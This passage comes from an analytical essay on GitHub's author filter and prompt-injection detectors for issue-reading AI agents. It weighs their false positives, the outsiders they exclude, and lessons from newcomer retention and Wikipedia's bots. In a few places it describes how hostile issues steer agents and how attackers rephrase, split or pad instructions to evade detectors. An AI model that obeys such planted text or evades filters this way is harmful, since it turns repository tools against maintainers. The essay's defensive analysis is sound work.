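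The dentist would probably get through, because her report is about appointments and clocks, and Shire and Kim's three detectors block between 1% and 5% of ordinary harmless messages. Khan, the researcher who found Cline's flaw, would have been much more likely to be blocked if his report had gone to an agent behind such a detector. A person who warns that an agent obeys hostile issues has to describe a hostile issue, and usually quote one, so the detector could easily block the warning as if it were an attack.

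People who quote commands may also be blocked. Li and colleagues give "sudo" as an example of a trigger word. It runs a command with an administrator's powers on Linux and similar systems, and some installation problems are hard to report without it. Ordinary program code seems safer. DistilBERT blocked about 3% of harmless code samples, and the detector that counts words blocked fewer than 1%. However, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks that used programmers' vocabulary.

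The same two detectors blocked about a quarter of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights and almost no harmless medical texts. Legal writing may resemble an attack because it is full of orders and obligations, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

Layout can also count against an honest writer. Shire and Kim took 333 of the harmless security messages and altered each one in three ways: putting it inside JSON (a data-exchange format), padding it with other text, or adding an official-looking opening. DeBERTa blocked 81% of the altered messages. An official-looking opening is a fair reason for suspicion, but many honest bug reports contain JSON or a long pasted log.

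The dentist might also write in Portuguese, or in English that she learned as an adult. Neither study measures what difference this would make, since Shire and Kim tested only English and Li and colleagues did not compare languages or dialects. A detector trained mainly on native speakers' English could plausibly make more mistakes about other people's English, but that is an untested guess.

### Exclusion by status and exclusion by wording

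At GitHub's default setting, the author filter would hide both the dentist's report and Khan's, and both people could learn this beforehand from GitHub's published rules. With a detector, they couldn't be sure of the result, which may even depend on chance in training. Shire and Kim trained DistilBERT five times, changing only the random starting point. It blocked 25% of the legal texts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so two projects could train the same detector on the same examples and exclude different people.

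A project that filters by author can also explain its decisions with little risk. If the calendar project tells the dentist that it blocked her because of her status, she can ask a maintainer to endorse her report, and an attacker who learns the same rule gains little. A project with a detector has a reason to withhold such explanations from the people it blocks. If the project told Khan which phrase had set off its detector, he could rephrase his warning, but an attacker could use the same information to rephrase an attack.

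GitHub Next argues that content filtering is a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers learn to rephrase their instructions, split them between several fields or surround them with harmless text, while maintainers must keep deciding how many false positives they can tolerate. Noma, for example, succeeded after adjusting its wording. Shire and Kim's results support the concern about false positives, but they don't show how well a filter holds up against attackers who adapt, because nobody adjusted the test attacks after seeing what the detector blocked.

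GitHub Next adds author filtering to whatever ability the model already has to recognize and resist hostile text. This gives some protection if an insider's account is used for an attack, but the combination is harder on honest outsiders. Even if a maintainer lets Khan past the author filter, the model may still reject what he wrote because it quotes an attack.

### What nobody has counted

A project choosing between these filters could compare how many honest messages each one hides for every attack it stops. Suppose that outsiders send the calendar library 1,000 messages in a year and that ten of them are hostile. At GitHub's default setting, with no endorsements, the agent would receive none of the 1,000, so the filter would hide 99 honest messages for each attack it stopped. A detector that did as well as DeBERTa did on ordinary text would stop nearly all of the attacks and hide about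 twelve honest messages, or a little more than one per attack.

If only one of the 1,000 messages were hostile, the author filter would hide 999 honest messages to stop it, and the detector would still hide about twelve. The detector looks much better in both cases, but this comparison assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the library's bug reports resemble chatbot questions, and neither assumption is safe. A single attack that gets through may also do more harm than hiding hundreds of honest reports, depending on what the agent can do.

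No one seems to have published counts from real repositories of attacks stopped and honest messages lost. Tests of detectors use collections that researchers assembled, in which about half of the messages may be attacks, and GitHub's documentation for its author filter gives no such figures. GitHub could start with the gateway's logs, since maintainers can already download just the runs in which the gateway removed something. Someone would still have to read a sample of the removed messages and decide which were hostile. Attacks that got through would be harder to count, because researchers would have to look for them in what the agents did afterward.

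## Who goes unheard when only insiders get through?

GitHub attached roles to authors long before its filter existed. Researchers have sorted older issues by those roles, so we can estimate how many issues the filter would have removed.

*University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025) gives the roles of 50,852 people who took part in issues about packages for R, a programming language popular with statisticians and scientists. In *How Do Developers Deal with Security Issue Reports on GitHub?*, Bühlmann and Ghafari (2021) collected about 249,000 issues from 182 Java projects and separated out the 3,493 that the projects had labelled as security problems.

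| Author's role | People in R issues | Ordinary Java issues | Java security issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 35% | 21% |
| Contributor | 12% | 34% | 41% |
| Hidden at GitHub's default setting | 91% | 69% | 62% |

An agent with the default setting would therefore have heard roughly one in twelve of the people discussing R packages. It would have missed a smaller share of Java issues, probably because insiders write many issues each and most strangers write only one or two. If set to "unapproved", the agent would also hear past contributors, but it would still miss about a third of ordinary issues and a fifth of security issues.

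The Java figures may understate how much comes from strangers. Bühlmann and Ghafari used the roles GitHub listed in April 2020, so someone who reported a bug as a stranger in 2017 and had a fix merged in 2018 would probably count as a contributor even for the 2017 report.

### What people outside a project know

The dentist knows what the library did to a real appointment book in Lisbon on the night the clocks changed. A maintainer who lives somewhere without summer time could work on the code for years and never see the fault. Users also notice awkward software more easily than its makers, who already know where everything is. *Characterizing Usability Issue Discussions in Open Source Software Projects* (2023) classed 305 of 1,734 sampled issues from five tools for writing code as being about usability. For one of those tools, Microsoft's editor VS Code, people also discussed whether users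 with disabilities could work with it. Insiders can raise such problems too, but a sighted maintainer is unlikely to discover by accident that a menu doesn't work with a screen reader.

Developers who use a library know how it behaves inside their own products. If a calendar library changes how it stores dates, its own tests may all pass while somebody's booking system stops working, and the booking system's author will find out first. Andres Freund, who found the backdoor in xz after noticing slow logins, had no role in that project. An agent that listened only to xz's insiders would have heard from Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the backdoor, but not from Freund.

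Neither group needs to send any code to be useful, but the people who do send it have left better records.

### Half the contributors and under 2% of the commits

In *More Common Than You Think* (2016), Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa studied "casual contributors", people with exactly one commit, or recorded change, in a project. They started with the twenty most popular GitHub projects in each of sixteen programming languages and kept 275 after removing textbooks and other unsuitable projects. Casual contributors were 48.98% of the contributors to these projects and made 1.73% of the commits.

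Casual contributors made about one in 58 of the projects' commits. If they had all stayed away, the regulars could presumably have made up the difference. Measured by commits, an agent loses little by ignoring occasional visitors.

For finding out what is wrong with the software, the number of people heard from matters more than how much each contributes. A project needs to hear about a fault only once, so the tenth report of it is much less useful than the first. Reports are more useful when they come from many different circumstances, and a regular with 500 commits still has one job and perhaps two computers. Half of the people who had improved these projects had done so only once, often because of a problem they had run into. In a survey of 197 casual contributors, 90 said they had contributed to meet a need of their own.

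An agent that sorts issues needs to find out what is wrong, so the 48.98% is the better guide. But counting people somewhat exaggerates the importance of casual visitors, since two may report the same problem and some report little of importance. Pinto and colleagues read 384 of the casual contributions and found that 29% dealt with documentation, including spelling mistakes.

Bug fixes made up 30% of the casual contributions, and some of these bugs were hard to find, such as a fault in Linux that appeared only when two operations coincided. Only 28 of the 116 fixes were connected to an issue on GitHub. The projects may well have first learned of the other 88 bugs from the fixes themselves, though somebody could have mentioned them elsewhere. When Pinto and colleagues asked 64 maintainers about the benefits of casual contributions, 13 mentioned fixes for bugs that would otherwise have gone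 unnoticed. Twelve complained about the time it took to review newcomers' code.

Some casual contributors are experts whose main work is elsewhere. One had a single commit in Linux but maintained a modified version of it for Debian, a widely used system built on Linux. This person had also reported several bugs and helped test fixes. GitHub's filter would rank such a person as a contributor, below the default level.

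The share of casual contributors was 68% for Capistrano, a tool for installing software on servers, but only 5% for the programming language Ruby. *Characterizing the Roles of Contributors in Open-source Scientific Software Projects* (2020) gives 29% for a sample of 5,000 contributors to scientific software.

None of these figures includes people whose contributions were all refused. Pinto, in *What are quasi-contributors and how common are them?*, reports about 70 such people for every 100 actual contributors, so roughly four in ten people who send code never have any of it accepted. Maintainers often refused these pull requests because the project didn't need them, but an unwanted fix can still reveal a fault that maintainers would like to know about. These people do not become contributors in GitHub's sense until a maintainer accepts something, however many times they try.

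### Outside security researchers

The best evidence on security flaws comes from *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), which covers the valid security reports for two web browsers: Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders sent 12,221 of Chromium's 25,358 reports (48%) and 1,837 of Firefox's 6,066 (30%). They also tended to find different types of flaws than the browsers' own staff did, so more staff of the same kind would not have fully replaced them.

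If a project misses one of these reports, it can't count on somebody else sending another. In the versions that ordinary people use, a second person independently reported about 9% of the flaws in each browser. That figure slightly understates the chance of a second report for a missed flaw, because people largely stop being able to report a flaw once developers repair it. Repairs took between ten and twelve weeks on average. If a flaw went unrepaired, both attackers and people who might report it would have more time to find it.

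Google and Mozilla pay for good reports, and a volunteer project like the calendar library will attract far fewer. Reports from strangers are also less reliable. In the Java projects, maintainers rejected security issues from people with no role about twice as often as those from anyone else. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that only a small fraction of the security reports curl receives describe real vulnerabilities.

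Many of the rest are still worth reading. In 2026 curl's maintainers worked through a batch of 45 findings that somebody had produced with AI. Stenberg counts five confirmed vulnerabilities among them and 36 ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it was meant to prevent. Only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, as reported, but 91% identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, mentions a similar result from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who found 22 issues after a week with curl's code, one of which was by then a confirmed vulnerability.

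A filter on public issues would miss some vulnerability reports anyway. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024) found that most maintainers prefer to receive them privately, usually by email, although some accept them as public issues. curl has also handled some of its less serious vulnerabilities in public on GitHub, which Stenberg hoped would spread the work among more people. A private address is most useful to someone like Khan, who knew what he had found. A user whose program crashes on a strange file may have found a serious security flaw without knowing it, and will file an ordinary issue.

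### Does the filter inherit older inequalities?

GitHub's filter uses the author's role, not their gender, race or country. People get their roles when maintainers accept their code or invite them to join. If maintainers favour some groups in those decisions, members of those groups will also be more likely to get through the filter.

Terrell and colleagues, in *Gender differences and bias in open source* (2016), looked for such favouritism in pull requests from 2010 to 2015. GitHub doesn't ask users for their gender, so they matched email addresses to profiles on the social network Google+ and identified about 1.4 million people as men or women. Maintainers accepted 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Among outsiders, women's acceptance rate was also slightly higher, at 62.1% compared with 60.7% for men.

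The result changed when Terrell and colleagues took account of whether outsiders' profiles revealed their gender. Women whose gender was apparent had an acceptance rate 12.0% lower than women whose gender wasn't, while the drop for men was only 3.8%. Insiders showed little sign of such an effect. People who use their own name and photograph may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the researchers also compared pull requests that were alike in the other respects they had measured. Among people whose gender was apparent, men still did better than women, but by only 1.2%. The researchers say they cannot prove from their data that bias caused the difference.

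In *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity*, Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan (2021) analysed 1.4 million pull requests, using software to guess which race or ethnicity people would likely perceive from each author's name. They allowed for the author's experience, the size of the change and other factors. Compared with names perceived as White, the odds of acceptance were about 10% lower for names perceived as Asian or Pacific Islander and 6% lower for names perceived as Hispanic. There were too few pull requests from people with names perceived as Black to draw a conclusion. The odds were 16% lower for people in Africa than for people in North America, and 19% lower when the author and the maintainer lived in different countries.

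These differences in odds are smaller than they sound. Maintainers accepted 82.6% of pull requests from people with names perceived as White, so the odds were about 4.7 accepted for every one not accepted. If those odds were 10% lower, the acceptance rate would be 81%. Race explained only 0.6% of the variation in outcomes.

A gap of that size would hardly affect who reaches GitHub's "unapproved" level, since that takes only one accepted change. The default level depends on being an owner, a member or an invited collaborator, and none of these studies examined how maintainers choose whom to invite. Nadri and colleagues do provide some indirect evidence, because they recorded who decided on each pull request, which takes a maintainer's authority. The table leaves out everyone whose name the software could not classify, a large group:

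| Perceived from name | Developers | Pull requests sent | Pull requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.4% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.0% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Hispanic | 4.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Black | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

People with Asian or Pacific Islander names were 12% of the developers but made only 6.3% of the decisions. Prejudice is one possible explanation. Another is that many projects started in North America and Europe and their founders are still in charge. The last column counts decisions, so a few very busy maintainers could have a large effect on it. The data ends in 2019.

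Employment also makes a difference. In the R packages, 17% of the people who worked for software foundations had a role high enough to pass GitHub's default setting, compared with 13% of researchers and 7% of people with no affiliation. Some of this gap is surely deserved, as foundation staff were also far more active. But an agent at the default setting is more likely to hear people who are paid to take part.

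All of this evidence is about human reviewers, so applying it to filters is an inference. A filter is fairer in that it can't react to a photograph or a foreign name, and it treats any two people with the same role alike. But it is also harsher, because a newcomer can't win it over as she might a human reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code about how they judge pull requests written with AI. When the author was a newcomer, respondents gave more weight to how she took part in the review than to the reputation on her profile, whereas GitHub's filter checks only her standing.

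The dentist is missing from the studies of gender and race, because they cover only people who send code.

### Insiders' complaints, reported as everyone's

The agent can't tell that anything is missing, because the shorter list it receives has no gap where the dentist's report used to be.

The dentist also can't tell that the gateway has kept her message from the agent. Her issue is still on the project's public page, and GitHub's guide to the filter doesn't mention notifying people whose messages are removed. If nobody replies, she will probably assume that the maintainers are busy. That would be a reasonable guess, because maintainers ignored people long before they had agents. In the Java projects, 29% of the security issues that maintainers had closed never received a comment.

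The maintainers can find out that the agent missed a report, but only if they open the gateway's logs after it has finished. GitHub's list of what a log entry contains doesn't include the message, so a maintainer would learn only that the agent had missed something from a stranger and would have to read the issue to discover the clock fault. She can do that at any time, since the filter deletes nothing, but she gave the job to an agent to avoid reading every issue. She has a good chance of noticing an attack that gets through, but a missed report gives her no reason to look.

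The problem is worse when the agent summarises. Suppose the calendar library receives 100 issues in a month: 30 from insiders, 35 from past contributors and 35 from people with no role, which is close to the proportions in the Java projects. Two complaints stand out:

| Complaint | Insiders (30) | Past contributors (35) | No role (35) | Everyone (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments move when the clocks change | 1 | 5 | 20 | 26 |
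| The project's tests are slow | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

A maintainer asks the agent for the main complaints. At the default setting, the agent reads only the insiders' 30 issues and answers that people are unhappy about the slow tests. It might mention the clock fault as something one person noticed. The answer accurately summarizes what the agent read but ranks the two complaints in the wrong order.

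The size of the mistake depends on two things. Let h be the share of issues that the filter hides, a the share of the visible issues that make a given complaint, and b the share of the hidden ones that do. The agent reports a, but the true figure for everyone is (1 − h)a + hb, so the agent is wrong by

h(a − b).

For the clock fault, h is 0.7, a is 1/30 and b is 25/70, so the agent estimates that the complaint makes up about 3% of issues when the true figure is 26%. If insiders and outsiders had the same complaints, a and b would be equal and the filter would not distort the summary, however much it hid. But people who work on a program and people who only use it run into different problems, and the difference is likely to be greatest for faults that never show up on a developer's own machine.

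Reading more insiders' issues would not correct the agent's estimate. After a year it might have read 360 of them instead of 30, and it would still put the clock fault at about 3%, now with a larger sample behind the figure. A maintainer who asked how many issues the summary covered could compare the answer with the total on the project's page and see that most issues were missing. If she asked only for the main complaints, she would have no number to check.

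## What happens to a community that turns newcomers away?

A maintainer who discovers a missed report can still read it, but its author may have left by then. The dentist might have repaired the clock fault, answered other users' questions and, after a few years, helped run the library. Whether she did any of this would depend partly on how the project responded to her first message.

### From user to maintainer

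In many open-source projects, a user can become a maintainer without being hired. She reports a bug, later sends a fix, and after enough good fixes someone gives her write access. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, explain that code review teaches the newcomer how the project works and shows maintainers whether she has good judgement and answers questions. The project gets better software and someone who may be able to maintain it.

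GitHub's roles mark a newcomer's progress, and maintainers decide when she gets each one. If they rely on an agent that can read messages only from people with a role, she will find it harder to earn one because the agent can't read hers.

Not everyone joins a project in stages. *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of large groups of related projects that found little sign of people moving gradually from the edge to the centre. In another study it cites, at least 52.5% of developers had contributed code before they wrote to the project's mailing list. Developers whom companies had hired to do the work joined quickly, while volunteers were more likely to go step by step. A filter on issues would therefore matter less to a company's programmer than to the dentist, who at first can offer only her report.

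### What stops people at the start

Steinmacher, Conte and their co-authors studied the period between a newcomer deciding to contribute to a project and having a contribution accepted. They reviewed 21 earlier papers, collected feedback from nine students who had to contribute to a project for a course, and received 24 written answers from developers. They also interviewed 36 people from 14 projects, including 11 experienced members, 16 newcomers who had succeeded and six who had given up. They labelled every difficulty and grouped the labels until one scheme fitted all the material.

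The scheme has 58 barriers. Forty-five are technical, such as getting the code to run, and 13 are social. Four of the social barriers concern the project's replies, which may be missing, late, rude or too hard for a beginner to follow. Six concern how newcomers communicate, including unclear messages, poor English and shyness. The other three are difficulty finding a mentor, some people's need for a personal contact, and messages that seem rude because of cultural differences. One Brazilian newcomer, for example, was taken aback by what he called the German way of talking directly.

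Only experienced members mentioned newcomers' communication as a problem. One said that when a question is hard to understand, they wait to see whether the person asks again more clearly. The person waiting for an answer can't know this, and may conclude that nobody cares about her question when a clearer version would have got a reply.

Unanswered messages came up in five of the earlier papers, but only one student and one interviewee mentioned them. Late answers came up in two papers, and one student and three interviewees mentioned them. More people mentioned the difficulty of finding a mentor. These counts probably understate how often messages went unanswered, because the researchers found most of their interviewees through mailing lists and forums. Someone who had written once, heard nothing and left would probably not have seen the invitation.

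One of the students reported getting no answer on a forum and then putting a lot of effort into something that somebody else was already doing. Another had to send more than one email and waited a week for a reply. "I was about to give up," the student wrote. Both had a course assignment to finish, so they had more reason to persist than most volunteers do.

Some obstacles may be useful. Steinmacher and colleagues cite research in which early barriers led to better contributions later, perhaps because people who take the trouble to learn a project's ways then do better work. This is a fair argument for asking the dentist to supply a test that reproduces the fault, but a poor one for an author filter, which excludes her regardless of how much effort she makes.

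### Do replies bring people back?

Several studies compare people who received replies with people who didn't. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, newcomers who got a reply to their first message were 12% more likely to post again. In Freenet, an open-source project, 29 people, or 10.5% of participants, got no reply to their first message and never appeared on the developers' list again. A study of four other open-source projects found that none of the newcomers who had waited more than 24 hours for a reply to their first question were still posting at the end of the study.

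These results differ greatly in size, and none shows how much the reply itself affected whether newcomers stayed. Clear questions on the right topic get more replies, and people who ask them may be more likely to stay anyway. On Usenet, introducing oneself could double the odds of an answer. A project could separate the effect of a reply from that of the newcomer's own traits by choosing at random which first messages to answer promptly, but few maintainers would want to delay the other replies deliberately.

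Many projects set targets for how quickly reviewers should respond. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, tells active contributors in its *Code Review* rules to respond to a request within one working day, even if only to promise a date or politely refuse. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) reports that Chromium's reviewers should aim to respond within 24 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, and that developers of the 3D graphics program Blender have three working days. FreeBSD and LLVM set no fixed deadline.

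A response-time target reflects what a project believes about newcomers, and that belief may be wrong. Mozilla planned to use its bug tracker records to test whether response times affected the chance that someone would contribute again. Even a clear correlation might not have meant that faster responses brought people back, since reviewers may answer promising patches first.

The team that makes Bugzilla, the bug-tracking program Mozilla uses, studied what happened when it stopped taking most changes from anyone. Bugzilla's *Results of Community Research* counts the contributors in every 30-day period since the project began. During each code freeze, when the team was preparing a release, the number dropped dramatically, and it recovered slowly afterwards. The drop is to be expected, because the count includes only people whose changes were accepted. The slow recovery is more interesting,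 because many people didn't contribute again even though they could. Someone with a few spare hours a week may find another use for them during a freeze and not fully return to the project.

### Refusals that people accept

A refusal seems to do much less harm when the newcomer agrees with it. For *Almost There* (2018), Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues wrote to 5,138 people who had sent code to one of 21 popular projects and never had any of it accepted. About 30% of the 335 who answered said that the refusal had demotivated them or prevented them from sending more.

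Of the 215 people who agreed with the decision, 37 (17%) felt discouraged, compared with 62 (59%) of the 105 who disagreed. The paper gives the second percentage as 62.6%, but that is the share of discouraged people who disagreed. The link may run in both directions, since someone who feels discouraged may also judge the decision more harshly.

Whether people agreed depended a good deal on the reason. Fifty-two people said their change duplicated other work or that another change had replaced it, and only seven of them objected. Another 25 blamed the maintainers' lack of interest, and 18 of them objected. Thirteen said the maintainers had ignored them. None of the 21 maintainers who answered a separate survey gave their own lack of interest as a reason for refusing code.

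Only 6.5% of the people invited took part in the main survey, and those with a grievance may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The survey measured how people felt, not whether they came back. About 85% of this group had tried only once, but many casual contributors only want to make one change, so this doesn't show that a refusal put them off.

Most refused contributors got some attention. In 13 of the 21 projects, refused pull requests had more comments than accepted ones, and 89% of those surveyed found the comments constructive. If nobody answers the dentist, she has no decision to accept or dispute, and she is most like the thirteen people who were ignored.

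Newcomers who want to avoid a refusal can find plenty of advice. Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024), in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, collected 15 recommendations from earlier research and tested them on 1,155 GitHub projects and five large projects that use another review system. Despite the title, they measured whether maintainers accepted a change, not how long its author stayed. In seven of the eight datasets, fixing bugs and adding few lines of code were each associated with higher acceptance for newcomers.

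Some of the advice works only at the beginning. In the busiest GitHub projects, a newcomer's documentation-only change had 5.4 times the odds of acceptance of one with no documentation. Documentation made almost no difference for people who already had a change accepted. Newcomers to GitHub projects also did better with simple changes, while established contributors did better with complicated ones. Turzo and colleagues infer that newcomers who want to stay should move on to harder work. This is sensible advice, but they can't tell from their data whether following it keeps anyone in a project.

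None of the 15 recommendations can help someone whose message goes unread. Two of them, responding quickly to reviewers and patiently revising the code, are useful only after a reviewer has replied.

### How Wikipedia's defences affected well-meaning editors

Wikipedia is the closest precedent for a protective filter with side effects. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia, and other editors check each change afterwards and can revert it, which restores an earlier version of the article. The English Wikipedia grew very quickly between 2004 and 2007 and reached 56,400 active editors (people who made at least five edits a month) in March 2007. Then the number began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, argue that the defences Wikipedia had built to cope with its growth partly caused the decline.

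Some of those defences are automated. In 2006, when vandals were adding references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia, an administrator known as Tawker built a bot that recognised damaging edits by matching patterns in the text. By 2012, a later bot, ClueBot NG, was rejecting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within about five seconds.

Other tools make human editors faster. Huggle shows an editor a series of suspicious edits to approve or reject with a single click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's pages that let an editor remove all of someone's latest changes to an article and send a ready-made vandalism warning. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from a bot or a tool like these.

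Perhaps the newcomers had simply got worse and deserved to have their work reverted. To find out, Halfaker and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers examined what each person had done in their first session, without seeing when it took place. They put each newcomer into one of four groups:

- vandals, who meant to harm or offend;
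- bad-faith editors, who did damage for fun, for example by adding jokes as facts;
- good-faith editors, who were trying to help but did it badly, for example by writing one-sided text;
- "golden" editors, whose contributions were valuable.

The raters agreed less than the researchers had hoped when sorting newcomers into the four groups, so the researchers combined the first two and the last two, and asked only whether a newcomer had meant well. On that question, 93.6% of individual ratings matched the raters' collective rating. The researchers call everyone who meant well a "desirable newcomer", even if their edits were no use.

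The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, and then stayed fairly steady. Newcomers had therefore stopped getting worse about a year before the number of active editors began to fall. What changed during that year was how Wikipedia treated the desirable ones:

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
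| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The figure in the second row did not recover in the years that followed. Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, so reverts rose from roughly five people in the first period to fourteen in the second. The direction of the change is convincing, but another sample could easily have given different exact figures.

The researchers then modelled who stayed, using all 1,708 desirable newcomers in their data and taking account of when each person joined and how much they edited at first. In a model of this type, a coefficient b multiplies the odds of staying by

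e^b.

After an edit was reverted, the editor's odds of staying were about 0.61 times what they would otherwise have been (coefficient −0.50). If a bot or a person using a tool reverted the edit, the odds were also multiplied by about 0.12 (coefficient −2.16).

That second effect is very uncertain, though it looks large. With a standard error of 1.086, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01, which would mean losing almost everyone, to 0.97, which would mean losing almost nobody extra. The estimate for 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, about 0.51, is much more precise, but it includes vandals, whose departure was presumably good for Wikipedia.

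First-session reverts also can't account for most of the decline. Suppose that they had driven away nobody in early 2006 and everybody in early 2007, while other newcomers stayed at the same rate as before. The share still editing two months later would then have fallen from 25.6% to

25.6% × (1 − 0.182) = 20.9%.

It actually fell to 11.7%, so even this extreme assumption explains only about a third of the drop. Other kinds of rejection, or changes unrelated to rejection, must have contributed. For instance, editors deleted some newcomers' articles, and those newcomers were also less likely to stay. In the model, people who joined later were less likely to stay even when nobody had rejected their first edits.

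### Editors who click and don't answer

By custom, a Wikipedia editor who disagrees with a revert goes to the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert answers there. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often experienced editors gave newcomers any reply within a week. Editors who reverted by hand replied 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010. Those who used the software tool Twinkle replied 53% of the time, and those who used another tool, Huggle, replied 7% of the time.

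Twinkle and Huggle both speed up the same job, so automation by itself doesn't explain the difference. Huggle presents edits in a queue, with another waiting after each click. It may also attract people who would rather clear a queue than talk. In either case, the newcomer had followed the custom and usually got no answer.

The researchers found that 918 newcomers made 2,250 attempts to start a discussion with a bot after it had reverted their work, but none of the major bots could reply.

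The tools may also have changed how editors handled imperfect work. An editor who finds a useful fact in a badly written sentence can rewrite the sentence, but a tool that offers only "accept" and "reject" makes rejection the easy choice. The researchers suspect this happened but did not measure it. They also credit the tools with saving volunteers a great deal of work and think the encyclopedia would probably have been worse without the tools.

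The rules became harder to change at the same time. Wikipedia accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and experienced editors were more successful than newer ones at changing existing policy. The calendar library could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the dentist opened an issue to object to the author filter, the filter would hide that issue from the agent too.

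### What Wikipedia tried next

The measures that followed mostly aimed to give newcomers a kinder reception. Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues (2013), in *Tea & Sympathy*, describe the Teahouse, a pilot project by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to support new editors and introduce them to the community. The researchers were particularly interested in groups underrepresented among existing editors. Their findings were preliminary, and a pilot could hardly show whether the Teahouse would reverse a years-long decline.

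The evidence about wording is more direct. Steinmacher, Conte and their co-authors cite an experiment in which rewording the first warning led newcomers to contribute more afterwards. This is encouraging because the newcomers were still warned. Steinmacher and colleagues also cite research in which welcome messages, practical help and constructive criticism slowed the usual fall in newcomers' activity. According to Halfaker and colleagues, standard welcome messages worked less well than personal ones.

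Mentoring proved harder to organise. A study of Wikipedia's Adopt-a-user programme found that most mentors cared more about establishing their own standing than about guiding the people they had adopted.

These results suggest that friendlier treatment changes what some newcomers do next. They don't show that Wikipedia regained the retention it had in early 2006. CommunityData's *Wikia rises and declines* lists several efforts to help Wikipedia's newcomers that rest on the explanation by Halfaker and colleagues, but argues that testing this explanation as a general theory requires observing many communities.

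### Refused, reverted or never read

Applying all this to AI agents requires some care, because an author filter does not reject anything, and a maintainer can still answer the dentist's issue. What she experiences depends on what the humans do:

| What happens | What the newcomer sees | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer refuses her change | A decision, usually with comments | The survey of people with no accepted code |
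| An editor or bot reverts her edit | Her work disappears, often with a standard warning | Wikipedia |
| The filter hides her message and a maintainer answers | An ordinary reply, perhaps a late one | Studies of response time |
| The filter hides her message and nobody answers | Nothing | Studies of unanswered messages |

Wikipedia's retention figures don't transfer directly to GitHub, because Wikipedia's tools undid people's work in public, while GitHub's filter only keeps an agent from reading it. Wikipedia's experience is more useful as evidence that a defence can work as intended and still change how a community treats people who mean well. The Huggle users were doing their job, but they ignored new editors, and that harm didn't appear in any count of vandalism removed.

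How much the filter harms newcomers depends on whether maintainers make up for what the agent misses. Suppose that a share a of outsiders would receive an answer without the filter and a share b with it. If people return at a rate r₁ after an answer and r₀ after silence, then the share who return falls by

(a − b)(r₁ − r₀).

In an example with invented numbers, an unfiltered agent would answer 100% of newcomers, while the maintainers of a filtered one answer 70% themselves. If 20% of people return after an answer and 10% after silence, the filter reduces the number who return by 3 in every 100. If the maintainers answer everyone, the filter doesn't reduce it at all. Nobody seems to have measured any of these four percentages for a project that uses such a filter.

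The filter could even help newcomers. If an agent handles insiders' issues, maintainers might have more time for strangers, and b could be higher than a. Huggle gives some reason for doubt, since its users rarely spent the time they saved on each edit talking to newcomers. But maintainers who hand routine work to an agent may have different priorities from people who chose a tool for fighting vandalism.

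The calculation also assumes that an answer from an agent is worth as much as an answer from a person. Most of the research on replies dates from when people wrote nearly all mailing-list replies, and a newcomer may have returned because someone had taken an interest in her. An agent can thank the dentist within a minute and ask which time zone she uses, which is more than Wikipedia's bots could do for people who wrote to them. She might appreciate the speed, or she might feel that the project had left her to a machine. The finding that personal welcomes work better than standard ones doesn't settle this, because an agent can write a message personal in every detail without anyone at the project knowing that the dentist exists.

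These studies also leave open how newcomers react when they can see that others are treated differently. On the mailing lists that researchers studied, a newcomer who got no reply could suppose that everyone was busy. But if the agent comments on insiders' issues within minutes and never on the dentist's, she can see this on the project's page. She may take it as a judgement on her report, although it only reflects her role.

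A project could start to answer some of these questions with records it already has. Maintainers could check how many of the people named in the gateway's logs received a reply from a human and how many ever wrote again. They could then compare these people with outsiders who wrote in the year before the project turned the filter on.

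## Why do maintainers close the door, and which gates have they built?

Replying to newcomers takes time, and maintainers have less to spare now that anyone can produce a plausible contribution in minutes. A stranger who wanted to repair the calendar library used to have to learn something about its code first. Many gave up at that stage, and the maintainers never heard from them. Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you* that this effort was also a signal to maintainers. Someone who had spent several evenings on a change had probably written something worth reading, and even if the code was weak, her interest suggested she might be worth teaching.

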